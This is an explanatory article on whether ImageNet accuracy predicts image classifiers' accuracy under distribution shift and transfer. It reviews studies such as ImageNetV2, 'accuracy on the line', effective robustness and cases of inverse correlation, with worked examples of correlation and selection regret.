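# Is validation on ImageNet alone a sound proxy for out-of-domain generalisation of image classifiers?

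## ImageNet, validation sets and what it means for one score to stand in for another

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until it labels most of a large set of example images correctly. For more than a decade, researchers have compared these networks mainly by their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Many people want to use the networks on other kinds of images, such as medical scans, satellite tiles, sketches or night-time photographs from wildlife cameras. They often lack the labelled data or computing time to test every candidate on those images, so they use ImageNet accuracy as a proxy and assume that the network with the higher score will also do better on their own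 data. How safe this assumption is depends on how they use the network and how much they infer from the score.

### The dataset

ImageNet began in 2009 as an attempt to collect pictures for most of the nouns in English. It took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms into concepts arranged in a hierarchy. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories. In papers, however, accuracy "on ImageNet" usually refers to accuracy on a smaller, fixed part of this collection, the 1,000-class dataset from a 2012 competition called the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC-2012).

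*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the dataset. They chose 1,000 categories, none a subtype of another, and searched for each category's WordNet synonyms on several image search engines. They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more images. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then voted on whether each image showed its category, and the organisers kept only images with a convincing majority. The dataset has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

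ImageNet is a broad but uneven sample of web photographs, and about 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Its labels are also less accurate than the organisers' own check suggested. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 errors in 1,500 test images, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, asked an animal expert to review a few difficult classes and found that only one of the validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" is correct. Most of the rest show domestic ferrets. They also estimate that between 15% and 21% of validation images contain objects from more than one ImageNet class, although each image has only one accepted label. A network can therefore be marked wrong for a defensible answer, and a gap of a few tenths of a point between two strong networks may be partly due to such images.

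### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning researchers usually divide labelled data into three parts. They fit the network's weights to the training set, use the validation set to make the decisions that training leaves open, and use the test set to estimate how good the finished network is.

Researchers use a validation set to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. These include the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights, and augmentation, the random cropping, flipping or recolouring of training images. They train several networks with different settings, score each on the validation set and keep the best. They can choose a network design or decide when to stop training in the same way, and all of these choices are called model selection. The chosen network's validation score tends to be slightly too high, because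 it was selected partly for luck on those particular images, so the test set should stay unused until the end. For example, *Segmentation of Roots in Soil with U-Net* (2019), a small study of plant root photographs, used 29 images for training, 9 for validation and 10 for a test score that the researchers computed once.

ImageNet research often departs from the textbook practice of keeping validation and test sets separate. The organisers never released the labels of the 2012 test images, so competitors had to send their predictions to a server that accepted a limited number of requests. The 50,000 validation images came with labels and could be used without limit. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe that most publications report accuracy on the validation set, and that researchers also commonly tune hyperparameters and develop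 new designs on it. They use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet. A few researchers use other images for validation. *Evolutionary Neural Cascade Search across Supernetworks* (2022), a study of automated network design, treats the 50,000 images as test data and makes its selections on 20,683 images from ImageNetV2, a later collection that Recht and colleagues assembled to resemble the original.

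A published "ImageNet validation accuracy" may have been used for final evaluation, for tuning, or for both. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets conditions for reading a benchmark score as an estimate of accuracy on new images of the same kind. One is that the evaluation data be independent of the models, and using the same data for tuning and final evaluation strains that condition. The training and validation images also differ somewhat in kind. According to Recht and colleagues, the training images came from several search engines and the validation images almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Kisel and colleagues report that the training images for "canoe" are mostly canoes, while the validation images are all kayaks.

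"Validation" has another meaning in research on few-shot learning, where a classifier has to learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Benchmarks in this field split ImageNet by class instead of by image. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a split that uses 712 of the 1,000 classes for training, 158 for validation and 130 for testing. The validation classes are all those under "carnivore" in WordNet, most of them dog breeds, and the test classes are all those under "device". The validation score therefore measures how well the network learns to distinguish unfamiliar animals using only a few pictures, and Meta-Dataset's experiments use it to select models even for quite different images. An older and smaller benchmark, mini-ImageNet, likewise splits 100 ImageNet classes into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

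The split works only if the network has never seen the held-out classes. Most ready-made networks have trained on all 1,000 classes, so *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) excludes ImageNet from its tests.

### Four uses of an ImageNet score

In the simplest use, the network keeps its weights and its 1,000 classes and is tested on different images of those classes, such as newer photographs, drawings, or pictures with blur or noise. Nothing is trained on the target images, so accuracy on them depends only on how well the network still classifies after the change in images.

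More often the classes change as well. A practitioner takes a network trained on ImageNet and replaces its last layer, which has one output per ImageNet class, with a new layer for the target classes, say five grades of an eye disease. The practitioner then either trains only the new layer and keeps the other weights fixed, which is called linear probing, or continues training the whole network, which is called fine-tuning. Renggli, Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Which Model to Transfer?*, studied this kind of reuse with 46 ready-made networks and 19 target tasks, which ranged from recognising flowers to reading medical and satellite images and counting objects in artificial scenes. Each task had 1,000 labelled examples for training and validation together. The paper describes the most popular way of choosing a network as taking the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy, which means taking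 the same network for every task.

Training from scratch carries over much less from ImageNet, because the weights start at random values and are trained only on the target data. ImageNet contributes only the choice of architecture (how many layers, of what type, in what arrangement) and perhaps the hyperparameters. An architecture that performs best with 1.28 million training images may be the wrong size for five thousand.

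In few-shot learning, the trained weights carry over together with a procedure for using them. Evaluation is done in episodes. In each one, the classifier receives a few labelled images of each of several new classes, such as five pictures each of ten unfamiliar fungi, and must sort further images, called queries, into those classes. One well-known method, the prototypical network, averages the network's outputs over the labelled images of each class and assigns each query to the class with the nearest average. *Deep Metric Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2021), a review of the field, describes a standard setting in which the network trains only on ImageNet classes and is then tested on episodes from a dozen other datasets. Each episode has so few labelled images that hardly any are left for choosing between models, so the temptation to choose on ImageNet is strongest here.

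### Level, order and choice

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish two inferences that are often conflated under the word "generalisation". The first is from a benchmark score to accuracy on fresh images from the same distribution, and a large random sample is nearly enough to justify it. The second, which they call extrapolation, is from one benchmark to another, and random sampling does nothing to justify it. Using ImageNet as a proxy for scans or sketches is extrapolation, and people who do it may be relying on any of three claims.

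In the first sense, ImageNet accuracy stands in for target accuracy if we can use a network's ImageNet score, say 80%, to predict its approximate score on the target. A hospital needs this kind of prediction to decide whether a network is good enough to use. The two scores can differ as long as a formula relates them, but fitting that formula requires measuring target accuracy for at least some networks.

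The second claim is that rankings carry over, so a network that beats another on ImageNet will also beat it on the target. A field relies on this claim whenever it adopts a new design because of its ImageNet results. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence on ImageNet and conclude that it supports inferences about rankings much better than inferences about absolute scores.

The third claim is that the network with the best ImageNet score is also at or near the top on the target. It matters most in practice because most users will deploy one network and never learn how the others would have done.

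An ImageNet score can be a good proxy in one of these senses and a poor one in another. Every network may lose twenty points on the target while the ranking stays the same. Among ten networks, ImageNet may put 44 of the 45 possible pairs in the right order and still rank the wrong network first, and the true best network may be better by any margin. The ImageNet winner can also be an excellent choice even when the networks below it are badly ordered.

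### Measuring agreement between two datasets

Each claim needs its own measure, and an invented example with four networks shows how far the measures can diverge.

| Network | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Source rank | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 78 | 66 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 76 | 64 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 4 | 4 |

Pearson correlation, written r, describes how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line. To compute it, we subtract each column's mean from its entries, multiply the two deviations for each network and add up the products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. In the example, the means are 76 and 60. The source deviations are 4, 2, 0 and −6, and the target deviations are 0, 6, 4 and −10. This gives r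 = 72 / √(56 × 152) ≈ 0.78, which many readers would call a strong relation.

Spearman's ρ uses the networks' ranks rather than their accuracies. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a network's two ranks and n is the number of networks. A drops two places, B and C each rise by one, and D keeps its rank, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of networks that rank in the same order on both datasets, minus the number that rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four networks make six pairs, and two of these, A–B and A–C, rank in opposite orders, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. τ is useful because it converts directly into the share of mis-ordered pairs, (1 − τ)/2, which is two in six here. A τ of 0 means that half the pairs are in the wrong order, as expected by chance, and even a τ of 0.8 leaves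 one pair in ten in the wrong order.

Selection regret measures what a user loses by choosing a model on its source accuracy, which none of these numbers does. It is the target accuracy of the best available candidate minus that of the candidate with the highest source accuracy. A ranks first on the source but scores 60 on the target, where B would have scored 66, so the regret is 6 points. Renggli and colleagues generalise this by allowing a search strategy to return several networks. They fine-tune all of them and compare the best of the set with the best in the whole pool, averaging over the randomness of training. In the example, a user who could try the two networks with the highest source accuracy would have tried both A and B, and the regret would have been zero.

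The four target accuracies average 60, so a user who picked one of the four networks at random would also expect to lose 6 points against B. Choosing by source accuracy therefore does exactly as well here as choosing at random, even though the correlation between source and target accuracy is 0.78. That correlation comes almost entirely from D, which is poor on both datasets and which nobody would have picked.

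Regret also depends on which candidates are available. If a fifth network joins the pool with 65 on the source and 75 on the target, the regret of choosing A rises to 15 points, even though A has not changed. Regret can be large in a mixed pool. In their paper on *SHiFT*, a search tool for ready-made networks, Renggli, Yao and colleagues (2022) report that a poor choice could produce a 43% gap in target accuracy in their experiments.

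### Narrow ranges and easy targets

Suppose a researcher drops D from the comparison because it is too weak. The correlation across the remaining three networks is r ≈ −0.65. The researcher could therefore report either a strong positive relation or a fairly strong negative one, depending on whether the sample includes a network that no one would use.

Part of the explanation is range restriction. Correlation depends on the size of the trend relative to the scatter around it, and when networks have similar source accuracies, the trend accounts for little of the variation in target accuracy. If target accuracy rises by b points on average for each point of source accuracy, the source accuracies have standard deviation s, and the scatter around the line has standard deviation e, then r = bs / √(b²s² + e²). With b = 1 and e = 2 points, r ≈ 0.98 when s is 10 points, but only about 0.45 when s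 is 1 point. The line is the same in both cases, so one more point of source accuracy still goes with one more point of target accuracy on average.

Statisticians know the problem well from entrance examinations, where universities see later results only for the applicants they admitted. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores correlated at 0.57 with their later success. Among the 20% who were admitted, the correlation was 0.37. Most of the fall came from the narrower range, and a small part from the admission rule, which let good school grades make up for a poor test. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, discuss a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index correlated at 0.85. The study's researchers then treated the differences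 between the correlations within separate weight bands as meaningful.

The networks that Recht and colleagues tested score from 21% to 83% on the ImageNet validation set, and a high correlation is easy to get over so wide a range. It is little help in choosing between two networks at 82%. A low correlation among the leading networks is also weak evidence that the relation has broken down. The slope of the line is a better guide, because restricting the range of ImageNet accuracy does not change the expected slope as long as the relation is linear.

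Range restriction cannot fully explain the invented example, because a narrower range pulls a correlation towards zero but does not tend to reverse its sign. The slope is about 1.3 target points per source point with all four networks, and −1 without D. Three networks are too few to estimate a slope reliably. The line through all four predicts that A should beat C by about 5 points, but single networks stray from that line by up to 5 points, so a reversal among three of them could easily be chance. If the same reversal appeared across fifty strong networks, chance would no longer explain it. The reversal would suggest that the relation bends, and that whatever adds the last few points on the source lowers accuracy on the target.

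Easy targets also distort the measures through a ceiling effect. When every network gets nearly everything right, accuracies bunch together just below 100% and small chance differences determine their ranking. Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, was long a standard test of few-shot learning, but Triantafillou and colleagues complain that most recent methods did so well on it that comparisons between them had become mostly uninformative.

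If A, B, C and D scored 99.1, 99.3, 99.2 and 98.9 on such a target, their order would be the same as before. ρ would still be 0.4 and τ 0.33, so judged by rank correlation alone, the proxy would be equally bad on both targets. Yet the regret would shrink from 6 points to 0.2, which is two images in a test set of 1,000 and could easily be due to chance. Whether 0.2 points is negligible depends partly on how serious an error is. Renggli and colleagues also use a relative regret, which divides the regret by the error rate of the chosen network. By that measure the easy target looks worse than the hard one, because B would make 22% fewer errors than A on the easy target and only 15% fewer on the original. The difference hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but for a clinic that screens a million scans a year it would mean 2,000 avoidable mistakes, if the gap were real.

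## The same classes in different images: when ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

Researchers call it a distribution shift when the images change but the network's weights and classes stay the same. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new images of the kind the network was trained on, which for a network trained on ImageNet is its ImageNet score. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the changed images, which is what the user wants to know.

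### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht and colleagues made the shift as small as they could. To build ImageNetV2, they searched Flickr again for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. They also tried to match the mix of search terms within each class. They drew 10,000 images from the pictures that passed and ran published networks on them without retraining.

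Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. The network that did best on the old validation images went from 82.9% on those images to 72.2% on the new ones. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, went from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Bad luck in drawing the new images cannot explain a fall of this size, because 10,000 images pin accuracy down to within about one point. Years of tuning on the validation set were a more worrying candidate, because part of the published progress might have been specific to those images. In that case the newest networks, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. On the whole they lost slightly less. The line through all the networks, in percentage points, is

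new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. That leaves a difference in the images themselves. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the old accuracies came back almost exactly.

An ImageNet score therefore overstates accuracy by a wide margin, even on new photographs from the same website. The ranking, however, changes little. The first-placed network drops to third and the fourth rises to first, but both score 72.2% on the new images, so picking the ImageNet winner would have lost a user less than a tenth of a percentage point.

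### Lines across many shifts

ImageNetV2 is hardly another domain, and two larger studies examined how far the pattern extends. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including video frames and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied poses and settings. Where a test set covered only some of the ImageNet classes, they computed ImageNet accuracy on those classes.

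*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. Most were trained on datasets other than ImageNet, such as CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), fMoW (satellite images) and iWildCam (camera-trap photographs). The shifted images came from a dataset closely related to the training set.

Both studies transform the accuracies before fitting a line. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a linear trend in raw percentages must eventually bend, and a gain of one point means more at 95% than at 50%. Taori and colleagues use the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. Miller and colleagues use the probit, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. On the probit scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 50% to 84% counts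 as much as the step from 84% to 97.7%. Both transformations keep the networks in the same order, so ρ and τ stay the same, but they change how straight the relation looks.

For some of these fits, the table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation r.

| Training images | Shifted test images | R² | Source |
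|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | Miller and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ObjectNet | 0.95 | Taori and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.95 | Taori and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 0.83 | Taori and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 0.991 | Miller and colleagues |
| fMoW, 2002–2013 | fMoW, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | Miller and colleagues |
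| iWildCam, after ImageNet pre-training | New camera locations | 0.88 | Miller and colleagues |
| iWildCam only | New camera locations | 0.54 | Miller and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise | 0.44 | Miller and colleagues |

Miller and colleagues also varied hyperparameters, training time and the number of training images on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets. Each change moved models along the same line. Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy looks safe under these conditions.

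However, only the first four rows start from ImageNet, and all four test on photographs or video frames of everyday things. The satellite row relates accuracy on older satellite images to accuracy on newer ones, so using that relationship requires labelled satellite images. The study is good evidence that accuracy often carries over between a dataset and closely related ones, but it provides no evidence that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on satellite images.

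Some shifts showed no useful linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In Camelyon17, models classify tissue images from breast cancer patients by whether they contain tumour. The shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training set, with its own staining and imaging routine. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, Miller and colleagues found out-of-distribution accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

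ImageNet-A breaks the pattern in another way. It contains only labelled web photographs that a particular ResNet-50, with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than this ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above it each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A line fitted to the weaker networks would have predicted no improvement from the stronger ones.

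### Accuracy beyond the line

Where a line does exist, a network's distance above it measures what the ImageNet score misses. Taori and colleagues call this distance effective robustness and define it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of network f on ImageNet, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary network with ImageNet accuracy x. (This ρ is not Spearman's ρ.) They fit β to the 78 networks in their collection that were trained on the standard ImageNet training set without any special technique for robustness.

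Suppose network A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on the shifted images, and network B scores 90% and 76%. If the line from ImageNetV2 applied, it would predict 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B. A's effective robustness is then 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points and B's is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points. A has much higher effective robustness, but B classifies more of the shifted images correctly. Researchers can use effective robustness to check whether a technique improves accuracy on shifted images by more than its effect on ImageNet accuracy would predict. B is the better choice for a user who only wants the highest accuracy on the target images.

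Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested added no effective robustness to natural shifts, even when they helped against artificial blur or noise. Across the non-standard networks, effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception, but they added only 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A network trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection fell 0.23 points below the line, which suggests that more images alone are not enough.

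The deviations were much larger on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Some networks with extra training data scored up to 29 points above the line. One network without extra data, trained to withstand deliberately manipulated images, scored nearly 23 points above it. Two networks with the same ImageNet score can therefore differ far more on renditions than on new photographs.

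### How a line can arise

Classical learning theory only bounds the gap between the two accuracies by some measure of distance between the two kinds of images. Within that bound, the networks could come in any order after the shift, so the theory doesn't imply a linear relationship. Miller and colleagues therefore offer a deliberately simple model in which the two accuracies are linearly related.

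There are two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An image is a list x of d numbers. Images of class y are centred on yμ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum θ·x.

The classifier is right whenever y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The accuracy is therefore Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), and on the probit scale it is simply

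Φ⁻¹(acc) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

The probit suits this problem because it converts accuracy into the distance from the centre of a cloud to the decision boundary, measured in units of noise.

Now the images shift. The centre moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction chosen at random (and β is now just a number), and the noise changes from σ to γσ. A value of α below 1 weakens the signal, γ above 1 adds noise, and β pushes the clouds sideways. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

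Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/(γσ)) (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line whose slope, α/γ, is the same for every classifier, so only the second term can take a classifier off the line. The second term contains the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, and in d dimensions the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the cosine is about 0.003, so the second term is close to zero unless the shift along Δ is very large.

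With α/γ = 0.7, classifiers with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would fall to about 72%, 82% and 88%. All three would lose accuracy but keep their ranking, much as classifiers do on ImageNetV2.

The model assumes that the data form two round clouds and that classifiers are linear. Neither is true of photographs and neural networks, although in simulations Miller and colleagues found that two kinds of non-linear classifier followed the same line. Changing the shape of the noise is a more informative test, because the derivation requires the shift to scale the spread of the data by the same factor in every direction. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal noise to every pixel changes the shape of the cloud and should break the line. With this noise, R² was only 0.44, as the table shows. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same pattern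 of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93.

The most important assumption for users is that Δ is unrelated to θ. It fails if someone chooses the test images based on how the classifiers perform on them, as was done for ImageNet-A with a ResNet-50. It can also fail if a network has trained on extra data that resemble the target, or if the shift reverses a pattern the classifiers have learned. For example, if networks recognise cows partly by the surrounding grass and the target shows cows on beaches, the shift counteracts θ, most strongly in the networks that rely most on grass. Those may well be the networks with the best in-distribution scores, in which case the ranking itself can reverse.

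### Datasets where the order breaks down

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) assembled 172 pairs of datasets, with the same classes but different images in each pair. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks of nine architectures on the first dataset of each pair, producing more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks, and tested them on both datasets. The study measured in-distribution accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset, so its results apply to ImageNet mostly by analogy.

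Out-of-distribution accuracy rose clearly with in-distribution accuracy for only some of the dataset pairs. For others, nearly every network scored close to 100% in distribution, but out-of-distribution accuracies varied widely. In a few pairs, no network did well on the second dataset, and the rest showed no clear relationship between the two accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues found no pair in which out-of-distribution accuracy tended to fall as in-distribution accuracy rose. They concluded that maximising in-distribution accuracy was still a good strategy, and that in-distribution accuracy was the best single predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy among the in-distribution measures they compared.

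The averages are much more consistent than the individual pairs. Averaged over all tasks, the nine architectures rank in the same order in and out of distribution, apart from ties. DeiT has the lowest error rates, at 10.1% in distribution and 36.4% out of distribution, and DenseNet169 has the highest, at 14.5% and 44.3%. This ranking is useful to someone choosing an architecture for many unknown tasks, but someone with a single task cannot tell in advance which of the individual patterns it will follow.

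Wenzel and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy still helped to predict out-of-distribution accuracy after they controlled for accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset. Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet added little to the prediction. It follows ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly, but this relationship did not hold on the other datasets. High accuracy on ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence about accuracy after shifts in other kinds of images, such as wildlife photographs.

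Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argued that researchers had missed cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises because of the networks they chose to compare. They took ten DenseNet networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starts, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer repeatedly for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on the unseen hospital. Because the differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, they also trained groups of last layers with a penalty that made the layers in each group rely on different features. Accuracy on the unseen hospital then rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, and fell beyond it. When they plotted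 all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the falling pattern disappeared and the points formed a vertical streak like the one Wenzel and colleagues reported.

On four of five further datasets, they found that accuracy after the shift fell, to different extents, as accuracy before it rose. One of these, Waterbirds, pairs birds with backgrounds that match their usual habitat in most training pictures but often mismatch it in the test pictures. Such datasets are extreme by design, and the researchers concede that nobody knows how common the problem is. Wenzel and colleagues had also allowed that trade-offs could occur, but expected them to be rare in test sets not chosen adversarially.

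The two papers disagree mainly about what to advise. Wenzel and colleagues tell practitioners to concentrate on in-distribution accuracy. Teney and colleagues object that a study that discards every network with lower in-distribution accuracy cannot show how those networks would have performed on other distributions. This objection holds even if such networks rarely do better out of distribution. The papers have less to disagree about on ImageNet itself, because Teney and colleagues place the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 at the mildest end of their scale, where in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy well.

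In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later identified one set of conditions under which networks with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse after a shift. They used satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label, and corrupted the labels with probability 0.5. They then fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-trained networks with different settings. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted images. The relation was positive without the label noise, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise.

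The explanation fits the simple model above. A network can only reproduce a wrong label by giving weight to details unrelated to the class. These weights do little harm on familiar images, where the details average out, but a shift that changes the details also changes the predictions. In the paper's linear simulations, a larger dataset made the problem worse, because the same rate of noise leaves more wrong labels to memorise. ImageNet's labels have many flaws, but far fewer than half are wrong, and the lines in the first rows of the table show that these flaws have not reversed the ranking of classifiers on new photographs.

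The published lines may not be typical of the shifts that users face. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks cannot detect the harm they are meant to reveal. For example, a test for reliance on grass must include images in which grass misleads the classifier. They derive conditions under which a shift can expose such reliance. A strong positive line should not appear under these conditions, but most leading benchmarks show one. The paper's later version recommends looking for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, that change which cues go with which labels.

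If they are right, the many straight lines in the literature partly reflect which datasets researchers happened to build. The lines may still be useful. A benchmark of newer satellite images may test reliance on misleading cues poorly and still be a fair sample of the images a mapping agency will see next year.

Even when accuracy on a whole test set rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy, it can fall on some of the images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of images on which networks with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It found coherent groups that sometimes made up more than half of the test set. For example, if each extra point of in-distribution accuracy comes with a 0.2-point fall on 60% of the images and a 2.3-point rise on the other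 40%, accuracy on the whole set still rises by 0.8 points. Because the search looked for reversals, the groups are not representative of arbitrary subsets, but they matter to a user whose own images resemble one of them.

### Household objects around the world

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, studied geographic shift, which many deployed systems encounter. They used DollarStreet and GeoDE, which contain photographs of household objects taken by people in many countries. They matched the objects to ImageNet classes, ran 98 models on the photographs, and fitted a line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on each test set.

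| Test images | Points gained per ImageNet point | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 |

A 10-point gain in ImageNet accuracy was associated with an average gain of about 14 points across the sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, but only about 5 points on DollarStreet. The paper reports up to 2.5 times more progress on the standard benchmarks, and the slopes in the table give a ratio of 2.7. Some of the gap may come from different starting accuracies. Weak networks recognise very few sketches, so later ones had more room to improve there, which makes the slope in raw percentage points steeper.

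The R² column, however, shows that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on DollarStreet more closely than it predicts accuracy on sketches or renditions. A user choosing a network for household photographs from around the world can rely on the ImageNet ranking reasonably well, but should expect the better network's lead to be only about half as large as it is on ImageNet.

Gains in average accuracy can also be uneven across regions. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on DollarStreet's European pictures rose almost twice as fast as accuracy on its African ones, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. The best CLIP model, one of the largest in the comparison, was 17 points more accurate on its best region than on its worst. On GeoDE the regions improved at much more similar rates, so the widening gap may be partly specific to DollarStreet.

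### Web-scale training data

The lines discussed so far mainly describe networks whose labelled training images came from ImageNet or a similar dataset. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million images from the web and their captions. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, and CLIP predicts the class whose text matches the image most closely. This procedure, called zero-shot classification, needs no ImageNet training images.

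The largest CLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, according to figures collected by Richards and colleagues. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2, so CLIP's effective robustness is nearly 6 points, several times the gains that Taori and colleagues had seen from extra data. The gap is larger on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures. CLIP scores 88.9% there, while the best network without extra data in the earlier collection scored 57.8%. Many networks without extra data beat CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet, but a user who chose one of them for its ImageNet score would have got at least 31 points less accuracy on renditions than with CLIP.

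The simple model of Miller and colleagues leads one to expect something like this. Pre-training data can carry information about the direction of the shift, and then the network's weights are no longer independent of it. It is less obvious that the advantage should fade when the network trains further on a narrower dataset, but it often does. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained networks lay off the CIFAR-10 line when they classified its images directly, and fell back onto it after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. On camera-trap photographs, by contrast, fine-tuned networks kept a line of their own. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet had taught them to recognise animals from more angles than the wildlife cameras offered. (Choosing networks when target labels are available is a separate problem.)

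Web-scale training also makes it hard to say what "out-of-domain" means. Sketches are unfamiliar to a network that has seen mostly photographs, but not to one trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, many of which are sketches. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the same problem affects ImageNet-C, a long-standard test that adds blur, noise, fog and compression damage to ImageNet pictures. They easily found pictures with the same defects in LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned images scraped from the web, and they cite earlier work that found the same overlap for artistic styles. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect either an ability to handle unfamiliar pictures or training on similar ones.

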